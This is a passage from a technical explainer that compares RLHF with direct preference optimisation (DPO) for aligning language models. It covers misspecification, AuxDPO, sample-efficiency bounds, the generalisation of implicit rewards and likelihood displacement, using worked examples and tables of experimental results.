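| **Policy class contains the ideal policy** | Both methods reach the ideal | DPO reaches the ideal; RLHF does as well or worse |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF reaches the best policy in the class; DPO does as well or worse | Either can win; they tie if the two classes match |

The results for the cases where only the reward model or only the policy class is adequate have short proofs. If the reward model is exactly right, the second stage of RLHF maximises the true objective over all available policies, so no other method can beat it with the same network. If instead the policy class contains the ideal policy but the reward model is wrong, the ideal policy minimises the DPO loss because it predicts the true choice probabilities perfectly, while RLHF optimises for the wrong reward.

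Shi and colleagues show that the gaps can occur, using essentially the same one-parameter family of policies with a reward of 1 for both apologies and 0 for the excuse. All pairs are equally common. Comparisons of the plain apology with the excuse push $t$ up, and comparisons of the deadline reply with the excuse push it down by the same amount, so DPO stays at the reference policy however small $\beta$ is. RLHF can instead settle on either apology and almost never produce the excuse. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO scores 0.67 on the true objective, RLHF scores 0.89, and an unrestricted policy would score 0.96. Here DPO fails to improve the policy, while in the example from Gopalan and colleagues it makes the policy worse than it was at the start.

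DPO does better than RLHF when the restriction is on the reward model instead of the policy. Suppose the policy is free, but the reward model must score the excuse halfway between the two apologies. The best fit gives all three replies the same score, so RLHF has no differences in reward to optimise and stays at 0.67, while DPO reaches 0.96.

When the policy class and the reward class are both too weak, luck can decide which method does better. In one construction, the reward model can produce only one set of scores, which wrongly ranks one of the good apologies below the excuse. RLHF still beats DPO, by 0.73 to 0.67, because those scores happen to move the policy away from the excuse. In another construction, the reward class is richer, but the reward model learns scores twice as large as the true ones, so RLHF moves the policy further than the true reward justifies. This proves that a richer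 reward class can hurt RLHF, though DPO wins there by only about five millionths of a point.

Shi and colleagues observe that in all these cases, each method ends at the best policy in the policy class for its own reward, which is the learned reward in RLHF and the implicit reward in DPO. Which method does better therefore depends on which reward better guides the policy. They also prove that training DPO on fresh data (online DPO) cannot always close the gap when the weakness is in the policy class.

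### Why the policy may have the harder target

Which cell of the table describes a real training run? Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is the likelier of the two networks to fall short, because it has something more complicated to learn. A reward model has to learn one number for each finished response, $r^\star(x,y)$. A policy writes token by token, so it needs to know how promising each unfinished response is. The ideal probability of the next token $y_t$ is

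$$\pi^\star(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\star(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\beta}\right)$$

For the last token of a response, $q^\star$ is simply the reward. For any earlier token it is a kind of average over everything that might follow:

$$q^\star(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})} \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\star(s \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\beta}\right)$$

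The average is over the reference policy's continuations, so $q^\star$ mixes what people want with what the reference policy tends to write.

Suppose a reply to the professor has only two parts, an opening and an ending, and let $\beta = 1$. The opening "I'm sorry" can lead to a good ending, with a reward of 2, or a bad one, with a reward of 0. The opening "Unfortunately" always leads to a reward of 1. If the reference policy follows "I'm sorry" with the good ending 10% of the time, $q^\star$ for that opening is $\log(0.1e^2 + 0.9) = 0.49$. This is below 1, so the ideal policy gives more weight to "Unfortunately" than the reference does. If the reference policy writes the good ending half the time, $q^\star$ is 1.43 and the ideal policy gives more weight to "I'm sorry" instead. The rewards of the finished replies are the same in both cases, so a reward model would have the same thing to learn,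 but the policy would have to learn different probabilities for the openings.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size. They suggest this is why developers can get acceptable results from a small reward model but not from a very small policy. The same argument applies to how many comparisons each network needs.

A weak policy network hurts both methods, because RLHF also has to train a policy towards the same complicated target. It hurts DPO more because the same network also has to learn what people want, whereas RLHF uses a separate reward model for that, and the reward model's task is easier. But the argument for RLHF compares networks of equal size, and reward models are often much smaller than policies, as in InstructGPT. This makes it more plausible that the reward model is too weak to represent what people want,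 which is the case that favours DPO.

### Tests on a small language model

Shi and colleagues tested the table's claims in their small simulation, where a harmlessness model supplies the true reward. The policy was GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter language model from 2019. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, with 10,000 for training and 2,000 for evaluation. To weaken the policy class, they froze the first half of the network's layers and trained only the rest. To weaken the reward class, they trained only the last block and the output layer of a reward model. For an adequate reward class, they used the true reward itself.

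The results matched the predictions over three random seeds. RLHF did better with a weak policy and the true reward, and DPO did better with a weak reward model and a full policy. DPO also did better when both were weakened, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

However, the experiments don't quite match the comparison in the theorems. The DPO runs used online DPO, with exact preference probabilities from the true reward instead of noisy human choices. Instead of PPO, the RLHF runs sampled pairs of fresh responses and used a squared error to train the policy until the difference in implicit reward matched the difference in reward. This loss has the same gradient as the RLHF objective, up to a constant, so it is a fair stand-in for the second stage. But when both methods had access to the true reward, they trained on the same kind of fresh samples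 with the same information, and differed only in whether the loss was squared or logistic. An advantage for RLHF under those conditions supports the claim that the DPO loss is at fault, but it provides little evidence about how far offline DPO would fall behind PPO.

The weak reward model is a less clean test because it appears to have learned from the dataset's own safety labels, while DPO received preferences computed from the true reward. Some of its handicap may therefore come from the different labels rather than the frozen layers. Another run weakened neither network, so in theory both methods had the same ideal solution. RLHF still performed clearly better when the experimenters multiplied the rewards by four. Shi and colleagues expected this, because larger rewards make the online DPO objective a worse approximation to the RLHF objective during training. A gap between the curves is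 therefore not by itself a sign of misspecification.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO that keeps the single-stage loss. Each response in the dataset gets its own trainable offset $\delta$, which is added to its implicit reward:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

The offsets account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Without a constraint, they could fit every recorded choice by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. To prevent this, a second term in the loss multiplies each offset by the gradient of the reference policy's log-probability for that response, averages the results over the dataset, and penalises the squared length of the average. The offsets can then capture only patterns that no small change to the policy's parameters would alter.

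In the example of the three replies, $t$ moves the plain apology and the deadline reply in opposite directions, so the constraint forces them to have the same offset. On average these two replies beat the excuse by 1.5, and the offsets account for this margin, which the policy cannot represent. Then $t$ only has to fit the deadline reply's margin of 1 over the plain apology. This requires $-2\beta t = 1$, or $t = -0.1$ with $\beta = 5$, regardless of how many times each pair is compared. RLHF reached the same value under the approximation. In the numerical run with the unbalanced counts, AuxDPO reached an expected reward of 1.199, where DPO had fallen to 0.895.

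Gopalan and colleagues also fine-tuned three language models and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 (prompts with good and bad responses) and MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions). They measured accuracy as how often a model gave the better of two responses a higher probability. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy after fine-tuning. "Same" means they trained on part of the benchmark itself, and "other" means they trained on UltraFeedback, a large general-purpose preference dataset.

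| Model | Benchmark | DPO, same | AuxDPO, same | DPO, other | AuxDPO, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57 | 63 | 8 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56 | 67 | 14 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 40 | 46 | 6 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77 | 86 | 14 | 43 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53 | 62 | 11 | 22 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55 | 65 | −8 | 18 |

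AuxDPO beat DPO in every row of the table. On RewardBench 2, its margin was much larger when the training data came from a different source. AuxDPO also did better when the models had to write answers. Before training on UltraFeedback, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 25% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. After training, the DPO version answered 27% correctly and the AuxDPO version 39%.

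The experiments compared AuxDPO only with DPO and two of its variants. They show that DPO can be improved, but because they did not include RLHF, they do not show that AuxDPO matches RLHF or that RLHF would do better than DPO on these tasks. AuxDPO also required more memory. On most of the GPUs used for the 8-billion-parameter model, it reserved 81 GiB, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

### Does misspecification matter for large models?

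A network can be misspecified and still come very close to the ideal policy. Shi and colleagues prove that the value DPO loses is at most its largest error in the implicit reward difference between any two responses. If a large network can get all those differences nearly right, it loses almost no value despite being misspecified. But the bound is small only if the differences are accurate for every possible response, including kinds that nobody has compared.

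Gopalan and colleagues found some evidence that capacity matters when they repeated their experiments while training only part of each network. AuxDPO did much better than DPO in the most restricted runs, where they trained only the last block or a few small matrices inside it. The popular method LoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added parameters, restricts the policy class in a similar way. But AuxDPO kept an advantage even when all 8 billion parameters were trainable, which is hard to explain with the theory.

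UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs, so AuxDPO adds about 680,000 offsets to a model with 8 billion parameters. With so many more parameters than responses, the gradients for different responses are probably linearly independent. Only offsets of zero would then satisfy the constraint on the offsets exactly, which would make AuxDPO the same as DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the constraint only approximately, one batch at a time, and add a term that keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero. The gains may therefore have another source. For instance, a separate offset for each response could reduce the influence of mislabelled pairs.

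The same count suggests how misspecification would show up in a large model. Such a network can fit each recorded pair, so it need not fit one comparison worse to fit another better, as the one-parameter policy had to. But it can't adjust the probabilities of all the unrecorded responses independently. Fitting the recorded pairs therefore changes the probabilities of many other responses, and some of those changes will be wrong. This problem is hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure to generalise from limited data, which more comparisons of the right kind could correct.

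Another doubt concerns $\beta$. For networks in general, the analysis by Gopalan and colleagues assumes a $\beta$ so large that the policy hardly leaves the reference, which lets them replace the curved surface of implicit rewards with a flat one. Shi and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments. In the three-reply example, one can drop the approximation and calculate both solutions exactly, with almost all comparisons between the plain apology and the excuse:

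| $\beta$ | DPO's $t$ | DPO's expected reward | RLHF's $t$ | RLHF's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.94 | −0.11 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | −1.0 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 | about −20 | 2.00 |

The gap between DPO and RLHF widens as $\beta$ falls. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO almost always produces the plain apology, while RLHF almost always produces the better reply with a deadline. Assuming a large $\beta$ therefore simplifies the mathematics but understates the harm in this example. The assumption matters more for the repair, AuxDPO, which targets the approximate RLHF solution. At $\beta = 1$, that solution is $t = -0.5$, only halfway to the true optimum.

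Whether networks with billions of parameters behave like this is an open question. The largest model in either set of experiments had 8 billion parameters, and only the experiment with the 774-million-parameter model included an RLHF run for comparison. A direct test would train policies of several sizes with both methods on the same comparisons, keep the reward model fixed, and check whether DPO's shortfall shrinks as the policy grows.

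## Is a reward model easier to learn than a policy?

A network that can represent the ideal policy still has to find it from a limited number of human comparisons. If a reward takes fewer comparisons to learn than a policy, RLHF has an advantage over DPO whenever data are limited.

### Bounds for a limited number of comparisons

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, calculate how far each method falls short after $n$ comparisons. They simplify both networks to weighted sums. The reward of a response is a weighted sum of $d_R$ known features, and its log-probability under the policy is a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, minus a normalising constant. Training only has to estimate the weights. The shortfall is the difference in average true reward between the best possible policy and the learned one, with no deduction for distance from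 the reference policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case shortfalls are

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

Both methods also lose some reward because the KL penalty holds the policy near the reference. In theory RLHF can avoid this loss by setting $\beta$ close to zero, but DPO's bound has $\beta$ in the denominator, so it grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The best compromise for DPO is a $\beta$ of about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes its shortfall about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. The two methods' formulas then differ only in the number of features. If the policy needs 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO needs 100 times as many comparisons to do equally well.

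With equal numbers of features and a fixed $\beta$, RLHF seems to do better on small datasets and DPO on large ones, according to the formulas. For 1,000 features and $\beta = 0.1$, the formulas cross at 100,000 comparisons. This crossing probably doesn't reflect a real difference between the methods, because each formula describes its own worst case, and the two worst cases may be different problems. If the reward and the policy use the same features, the equivalence theorems apply, and Shi and colleagues note that the two methods then need the same amount of data.

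Nika and colleagues also argue that language models usually have fewer comparisons than features, which would favour RLHF. In that case, though, their formulas don't show which method is better for any $\beta$ up to 1. Both give values above 1, and the shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway because rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1.

The useful part of the analysis is therefore the dependence on $d_R$ and $d_P$. Nika and colleagues expect $d_P$ to be larger in tasks with many steps, where a policy also has to represent the value of each intermediate step. Their results favour DPO when the reward features cannot express what people want, because more data cannot remove the resulting error in RLHF, while lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows can reduce the error in DPO.

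### A two-token task with a simple reward

Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a reward model and a policy have the same number of weights, but the reward is much simpler. The model writes two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, and the true reward is

$$r^\star(a,b) = \beta\,\theta^\top \psi(a) + \beta\,\psi_1(a,b)$$

Here $\psi(a)$ is a list of $d$ features of the first token, and $\psi_1(a,b)$ is a single feature of the pair. The reward is sparse, meaning that only $k$ of the $d$ weights in $\theta$ differ from zero. A reward model has to find those few weights. A policy has to learn $q^\star$, the mixture of reward and likely continuations described earlier. For the first token, $q^\star/\beta$ is

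$$\theta^\top \psi(a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|a)}\, e^{\psi_1(a,b)}$$

The second term can depend on every feature of the first token, so the policy may need all $d$ weights even though the reward needs only $k$.

The theorem concerns the average squared error in the reward difference between the two responses in a pair. The table gives the theorem's rates, ignoring constants, for $d = 1{,}000$ features, $k = 10$ relevant ones and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ comparisons.

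| Method | Error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, limited to $k$ nonzero weights | $k \log d / n$ | 0.00007 |
| Reward model, with a penalty on large weights | $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$ | 0.008 |
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.001 |

The first reward model has about one fourteenth of DPO's error. A better way of fitting the DPO policy would not close this gap, because no estimator can have an error rate below $d/n$ once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$ (a million here).

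But fitting the first reward model means finding the right ten features out of 1,000, and there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets. The second reward model is practical to compute, but its guarantee is eight times worse than DPO's rate. Its guarantee would be better only below about 14,000 comparisons, where the lower limit for DPO no longer applies. The theorem therefore proves an advantage only for the first model, which is impractical to compute, though the second may do better than its guarantee.

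Shi and colleagues also bound how much value the final policy loses from these errors. With the same numbers, and again ignoring constants, RLHF with the impractical estimator loses at most about 0.26, while DPO loses at least about 1. The proven gap disappears at about 14 million comparisons, where the upper bound on RLHF's loss equals the lower bound on DPO's.

Shi and colleagues cite a measurement of sparsity in a pretrained reward model, where 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough. With 1,000 features, that would make $k$ between 42 and 75 and reduce the advantage from a factor of 14 to between 2 and 3.5. Developers also train reward models by ordinary maximum likelihood, without either of the special estimators, so they would benefit from sparsity only if neural networks tend to find simple solutions by themselves.

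To test data efficiency, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with DPO and once as a reward model. They did this separately for labels of which response was better and which was safer. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training comparisons. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward models learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did, for both labels. The experiment supports the claim that reward models need less data, but it does not show that sparsity is the reason. It also tests only how well the models judge responses and does not compare the text that the resulting policies write.

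### The same data and optimiser, but different results

Swamy and colleagues compared the policies themselves in the summarisation experiments described earlier. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 93,000 human comparisons to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged their summaries of 600 other posts.

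The offline and online runs used the same DPO loss and settings, the same fine-tuned starting model, and the same number of updates. The reward model also started from that fine-tuned model. The online policy generated all its responses in one batch at the start, rather than continually during training. Even so, the online runs had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than the offline runs. The gap stayed roughly constant when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons.

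A reward model could also improve a policy that had already learned from the same data. One round of online DPO on a finished offline DPO model raised the win rate more than a second pass of offline DPO over the human comparisons did. The online round also improved a separate score based on how well the policy fits the human choices and how close it stays to the reference, so the advantage is not only due to how GPT-4o judges responses.

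The data processing inequality implies that the reward model contained no information about human preferences beyond what was in the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations for why it still helped. They argue that five of these do not fully explain the benefit, but do not claim to have ruled them out.

Fresh samples may be valuable in themselves, since they reveal which of the policy's current responses are good. Swamy and colleagues answer this with a theoretical argument that fresh samples are not strictly necessary, rather than with an experiment.

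Any failure of offline DPO to keep the policy close to the reference does not seem to fully explain why it trails online methods. Both kinds of run used the same form of regularisation, and Swamy and colleagues cite work in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap without closing it.

Online training might instead be an easier optimisation problem than offline training. Both used the same loss and number of updates, which counts against the simple form of this explanation. In a subtler form, fresh samples add no information but make the problem easier to solve, like redundant digits in a Sudoku. More samples should then help more, but when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in the online runs, the win rate hardly changed.

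Varied data do not seem essential to the reward model's advantage. The original comparisons include summaries from many different models, and reward models might be better at using that variety. Swamy and colleagues therefore built a narrower dataset, in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose between them. A round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO model.

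However, on this narrower dataset, where both methods learned from the current model's summaries, online DPO that started from the fine-tuned model only matched offline DPO. The same comparison had produced the gap of 10 to 12 points in the main experiment, where offline DPO learned from other models' summaries and online DPO learned from the current model's own. This suggests that the source of the responses matters more than the theoretical argument about fresh samples implies, but the labels also changed from human choices to GPT-4o's, so the source may not be the only cause.

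The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues agree that they do. They compared an ordinary reward model, the policy's log-probabilities used as a score, and DPO's implicit reward, which also includes the reference policy. The ordinary reward model predicted unseen human choices best, and the implicit reward predicted them worst. The order was the same when each score was used to pick the best of many new summaries. But this doesn't explain why the ordinary reward model generalises better, because all three scores came from the same starting model and the same comparisons.

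Training settings may explain part of the difference. The ordinary reward models used ten times the learning rate and half the batch size of the other two. Swamy and colleagues chose the lower rate because it gave DPO policies a better win rate, but it may not be the best rate for predicting choices.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. Many problems in computer science have this gap. For example, a Sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check.

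The argument's second condition is that neural networks learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. A good deal of evidence supports such a bias in deep learning, though researchers disagree about its cause. If both conditions hold, the first stage of RLHF finds a fairly simple reward that fits the comparisons, and the second stage only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't optimal for any simple reward.

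This is compatible with the equivalence theorems, which assume a single best fit. When many solutions fit equally well, the simplest reward need not correspond to the simplest policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF matches direct maximum likelihood over the restricted set of policies, provided the policy network can represent the result. They know of no convenient way to restrict DPO to that set without first training a reward model.

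To test whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them, Swamy and colleagues had policies write many summaries of each post and used reward models of different sizes to pick the best. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one chose no better. This would be expected if judging summaries takes little capacity.

In a more demanding test, Swamy and colleagues checked whether the gap vanishes when judging is no easier than writing. They made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write. GPT-4o supplied the example summaries and the preferences. A round of online DPO improved the offline DPO model's win rate by about one point at most.

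They also made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A judge needs the reference summary for each post to compute this score, and a model that has learned that summary can write it out. In this setting, online DPO did no better than offline DPO, even though the offline model still had room to improve: a second pass over its original data raised its score slightly.

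Both results matched the predictions of Swamy and colleagues, which is good evidence for their explanation. But the ROUGE-L result has at least two other possible explanations. First, a reward model has no access to the reference summaries of posts outside its training data, so it may just have scored summaries inaccurately. Second, the offline data consisted of the best and worst of 25 summaries by the fine-tuned model, chosen by the true score, so offline DPO already had the kind of data that online DPO normally adds.

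The constant gap on smaller datasets is harder to interpret. If this explanation is right, the gap should vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the best policy without any preference for simplicity. Swamy and colleagues suggest that 93,000 comparisons are far too few. That may be right, but nobody has yet seen the gap close.

### DPO's implicit reward on unfamiliar data

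Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, studied generalisation on a wider range of data. They trained three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three preference datasets, then measured how often each reward gave the chosen response the higher score. On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward in 52% of comparisons, which is close to a tie. On five other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, but the margins were modest. The implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

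The other datasets differed from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. In one test, reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts scored summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but the responses came from a different language model. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

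A less accurate judge also led to a worse policy. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter DPO model for two more rounds on its own newly generated responses. In one version an explicit reward model labelled the responses, and in the other the model's own implicit reward did. The scores below are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions.

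| Judge of the fresh responses | Before DPO | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Fresh responses labelled by the implicit reward raised the DPO model's win rate by 1.0 point, while those labelled by the explicit reward model raised it by 3.8 points. Both versions used fresh samples and the DPO loss, so these can't explain the difference. In this experiment, then, most of the benefit of online training depended on having a separate reward model. However, the experiment tested only one small model, and its win rates were low throughout.

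### A good judge that cannot write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit rewards generalise worse for some reason other than writing being harder than judging. According to that explanation, DPO's network is worse at judging than a network that only has to judge, because it must also learn to write.

The implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy, not how high it is. Suppose that every correct response must score at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can achieve this while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy writes a correct response once in a trillion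 attempts, the trained policy can still write one only once in about 45 million attempts, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct response above every incorrect one.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard in large networks. The researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of routes, one correct and one incorrect. On new networks, the implicit reward scored the correct route higher 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward model did so 98.0% of the time. The policy behind the implicit reward generated no correct cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

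So a network can judge well without learning to write, and the difficulty of writing cannot explain why implicit rewards are usually less accurate. This contradicts one step in the argument by Swamy and colleagues, who say implicit rewards are less accurate because DPO has to learn something more complicated. It does not refute their main claim, which is about the policies. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may explain why DPO and RLHF policies perform differently.

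The experiment also shows that a nearly perfect implicit reward does not guarantee a good policy. Reinforcement learning would not easily fix this, because a policy that never writes a correct cycle never receives the reward for writing one.

### Reliance on surface words

Razin and colleagues explain the lower accuracy by how the two kinds of reward treat individual tokens. An explicit reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$, its hidden representation, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose that training changes only the weights and leaves the representations fixed. One update on a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ then changes the reward of a new response $\bar y$ in proportion to

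$$\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \big\rangle$$

The reward for the new response rises if its representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Representations largely capture meaning, so the reward for a paraphrase of the chosen response should also rise, even if the two share no words.

An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and the last layer of a language model has separate weights for each token in the vocabulary. If the chosen response is the single token "Yes" and the rejected one is the single token "No", an update changes only the weights for those two tokens, so the model learns nothing about whether "Certainly" is better than "Never". Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-token setting, an implicit reward is right exactly half the time on pairs of tokens it has not seen, however long it trains. An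 explicit reward model can rank those pairs correctly if its representations of the tokens reflect their meanings.

With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. Training tends to raise the reward for a new response that has the same tokens as the chosen response in similar contexts, but it can lower the reward for one with different tokens that would have fitted equally well. For example, training a model to prefer "Yes, I agree" may lower its reward for "Certainly, that's right".

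In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and trained four language models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time.

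Larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained all their weights. One set learned from UltraFeedback (chat) and the other from RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to math problems. For the chat models, "new wording" means paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and "new domain" means math and code. For the math models, "new wording" means a different set of math problems, and "new domain" means chat and code. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

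| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75 | 65 |
| Chat | New wording | 67 | 60 |
| Chat | New domain | 62 | 72 |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97 | 97 |
| Mathematics | New wording | 99 | 52 |
| Mathematics | New domain | 51 | 52 |

The explicit reward models did better on new wording in both sets. On new domains, the implicit rewards were ten points better after training on chat. After training on mathematics, both were close to guessing, so they were about equal. Razin and colleagues do not explain why implicit rewards would be better at judging mathematics and code.

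Razin and colleagues found a gap of ten points for chat on data from the training source, where Lin and colleagues found little difference. Lin and colleagues trained the DPO models for two passes over the data and the explicit reward models for one, with settings chosen by search. The size of the gap may depend on training choices like these.

### What would decide between the explanations?

The two explanations address different facts, so they could both be true. Swamy and colleagues try to explain why policies trained with a reward model write better summaries. Razin and colleagues try to explain why explicit reward models rank responses more accurately, though they suggest that reliance on surface words may also hurt DPO policies.

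The ROUGE-L test is consistent with both explanations. ROUGE-L counts matching words, so a reward that relies on surface words is at no disadvantage. The results on two-word summaries are harder to explain by surface words, because an implicit reward should do worst on short responses with unfamiliar words. The results on new domains are evidence against the view that explicit reward models are better only because rewards are easier to learn. If that were so, the explicit models trained on chat should also have judged mathematics and code better than the implicit ones.

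An informative experiment would add paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses to both methods' training data. If surface words are the main problem, this should help DPO policies more than RLHF policies and shrink the gap in win rate. If the main problem is the difficulty of writing, the gap should remain and be larger for tasks that require longer planning.

A second experiment would increase the number of comparisons until the gap closes, as Swamy and colleagues predict it eventually will. Human labels would make this expensive, but a simulated annotator like the one Gao and colleagues used could label millions of pairs. The responses in both runs would have to come from the same policy. Otherwise the result would mix the effect of the reward model with the effect of fresh samples, as the 10-to-12-point gap in summarisation does.

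## Can the DPO loss fall while the model gets worse?

For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends on a single number, the difference between two log-ratios:

$$\Delta = \log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The loss falls whenever $\Delta$ grows, however that happens. Suppose a policy initially gives the chosen and the rejected response a probability of 1% each. Training might raise the chosen response to 2% and cut the rejected one to 0.04%, or it might instead cut the chosen response to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.01%. Either way, the chosen response ends up 50 times as likely as the rejected one, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52. In the second case, about 1.5% of the probability has moved to responses outside the pair, and the loss is the same whether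 those are good or bad.

Each training step moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta)\, \big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and the factor in front shrinks as $\Delta$ grows. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for every response, a small update would always make the chosen response more likely. In a language model, the same parameters produce all responses, so making the rejected response less likely can also make the chosen one less likely.

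The DPO loss retains little of the KL penalty that should discourage such shifts in RLHF. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty counts only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, moving probability to a response outside the dataset incurs no penalty. If one of those outside responses has at least as high a reward as the recorded ones, the optimal policy cuts every recorded response, including the chosen ones, to at most 37% of its reference probability. This policy differs greatly from the optimal RLHF policy, yet both minimise the DPO loss on the recorded pairs.

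### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls while the loss goes down. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

To find out how little training data can cause displacement, they trained three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one prompt at a time, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and had single-token responses. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from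 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". (These figures are averages over ten prompts of the largest drop during training.) Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples, or the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Conflicts cannot be the cause here, because there was only one training example, and displacement also occurred in models that had skipped the fine-tuning.

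Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a language model scores tokens. A token's score is the dot product of its last-layer weights and the hidden representation of the text so far. In a simplified example, each token has one weight, which measures how negative the word is: −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The hidden representation is then a single number. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training has to lower that number, which also raises the score of "Yes" relative to both. The table shows the three probabilities as the number changes, with $\beta = 0.1$.

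| Shift in the representation | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Real tokens have thousands of weights, and training adjusts them too, but the result is similar. The chosen token tends to lose more probability when its weights resemble the rejected token's.

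For longer responses, the hidden representations matter as well. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden representations along the chosen and the rejected response. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from them,

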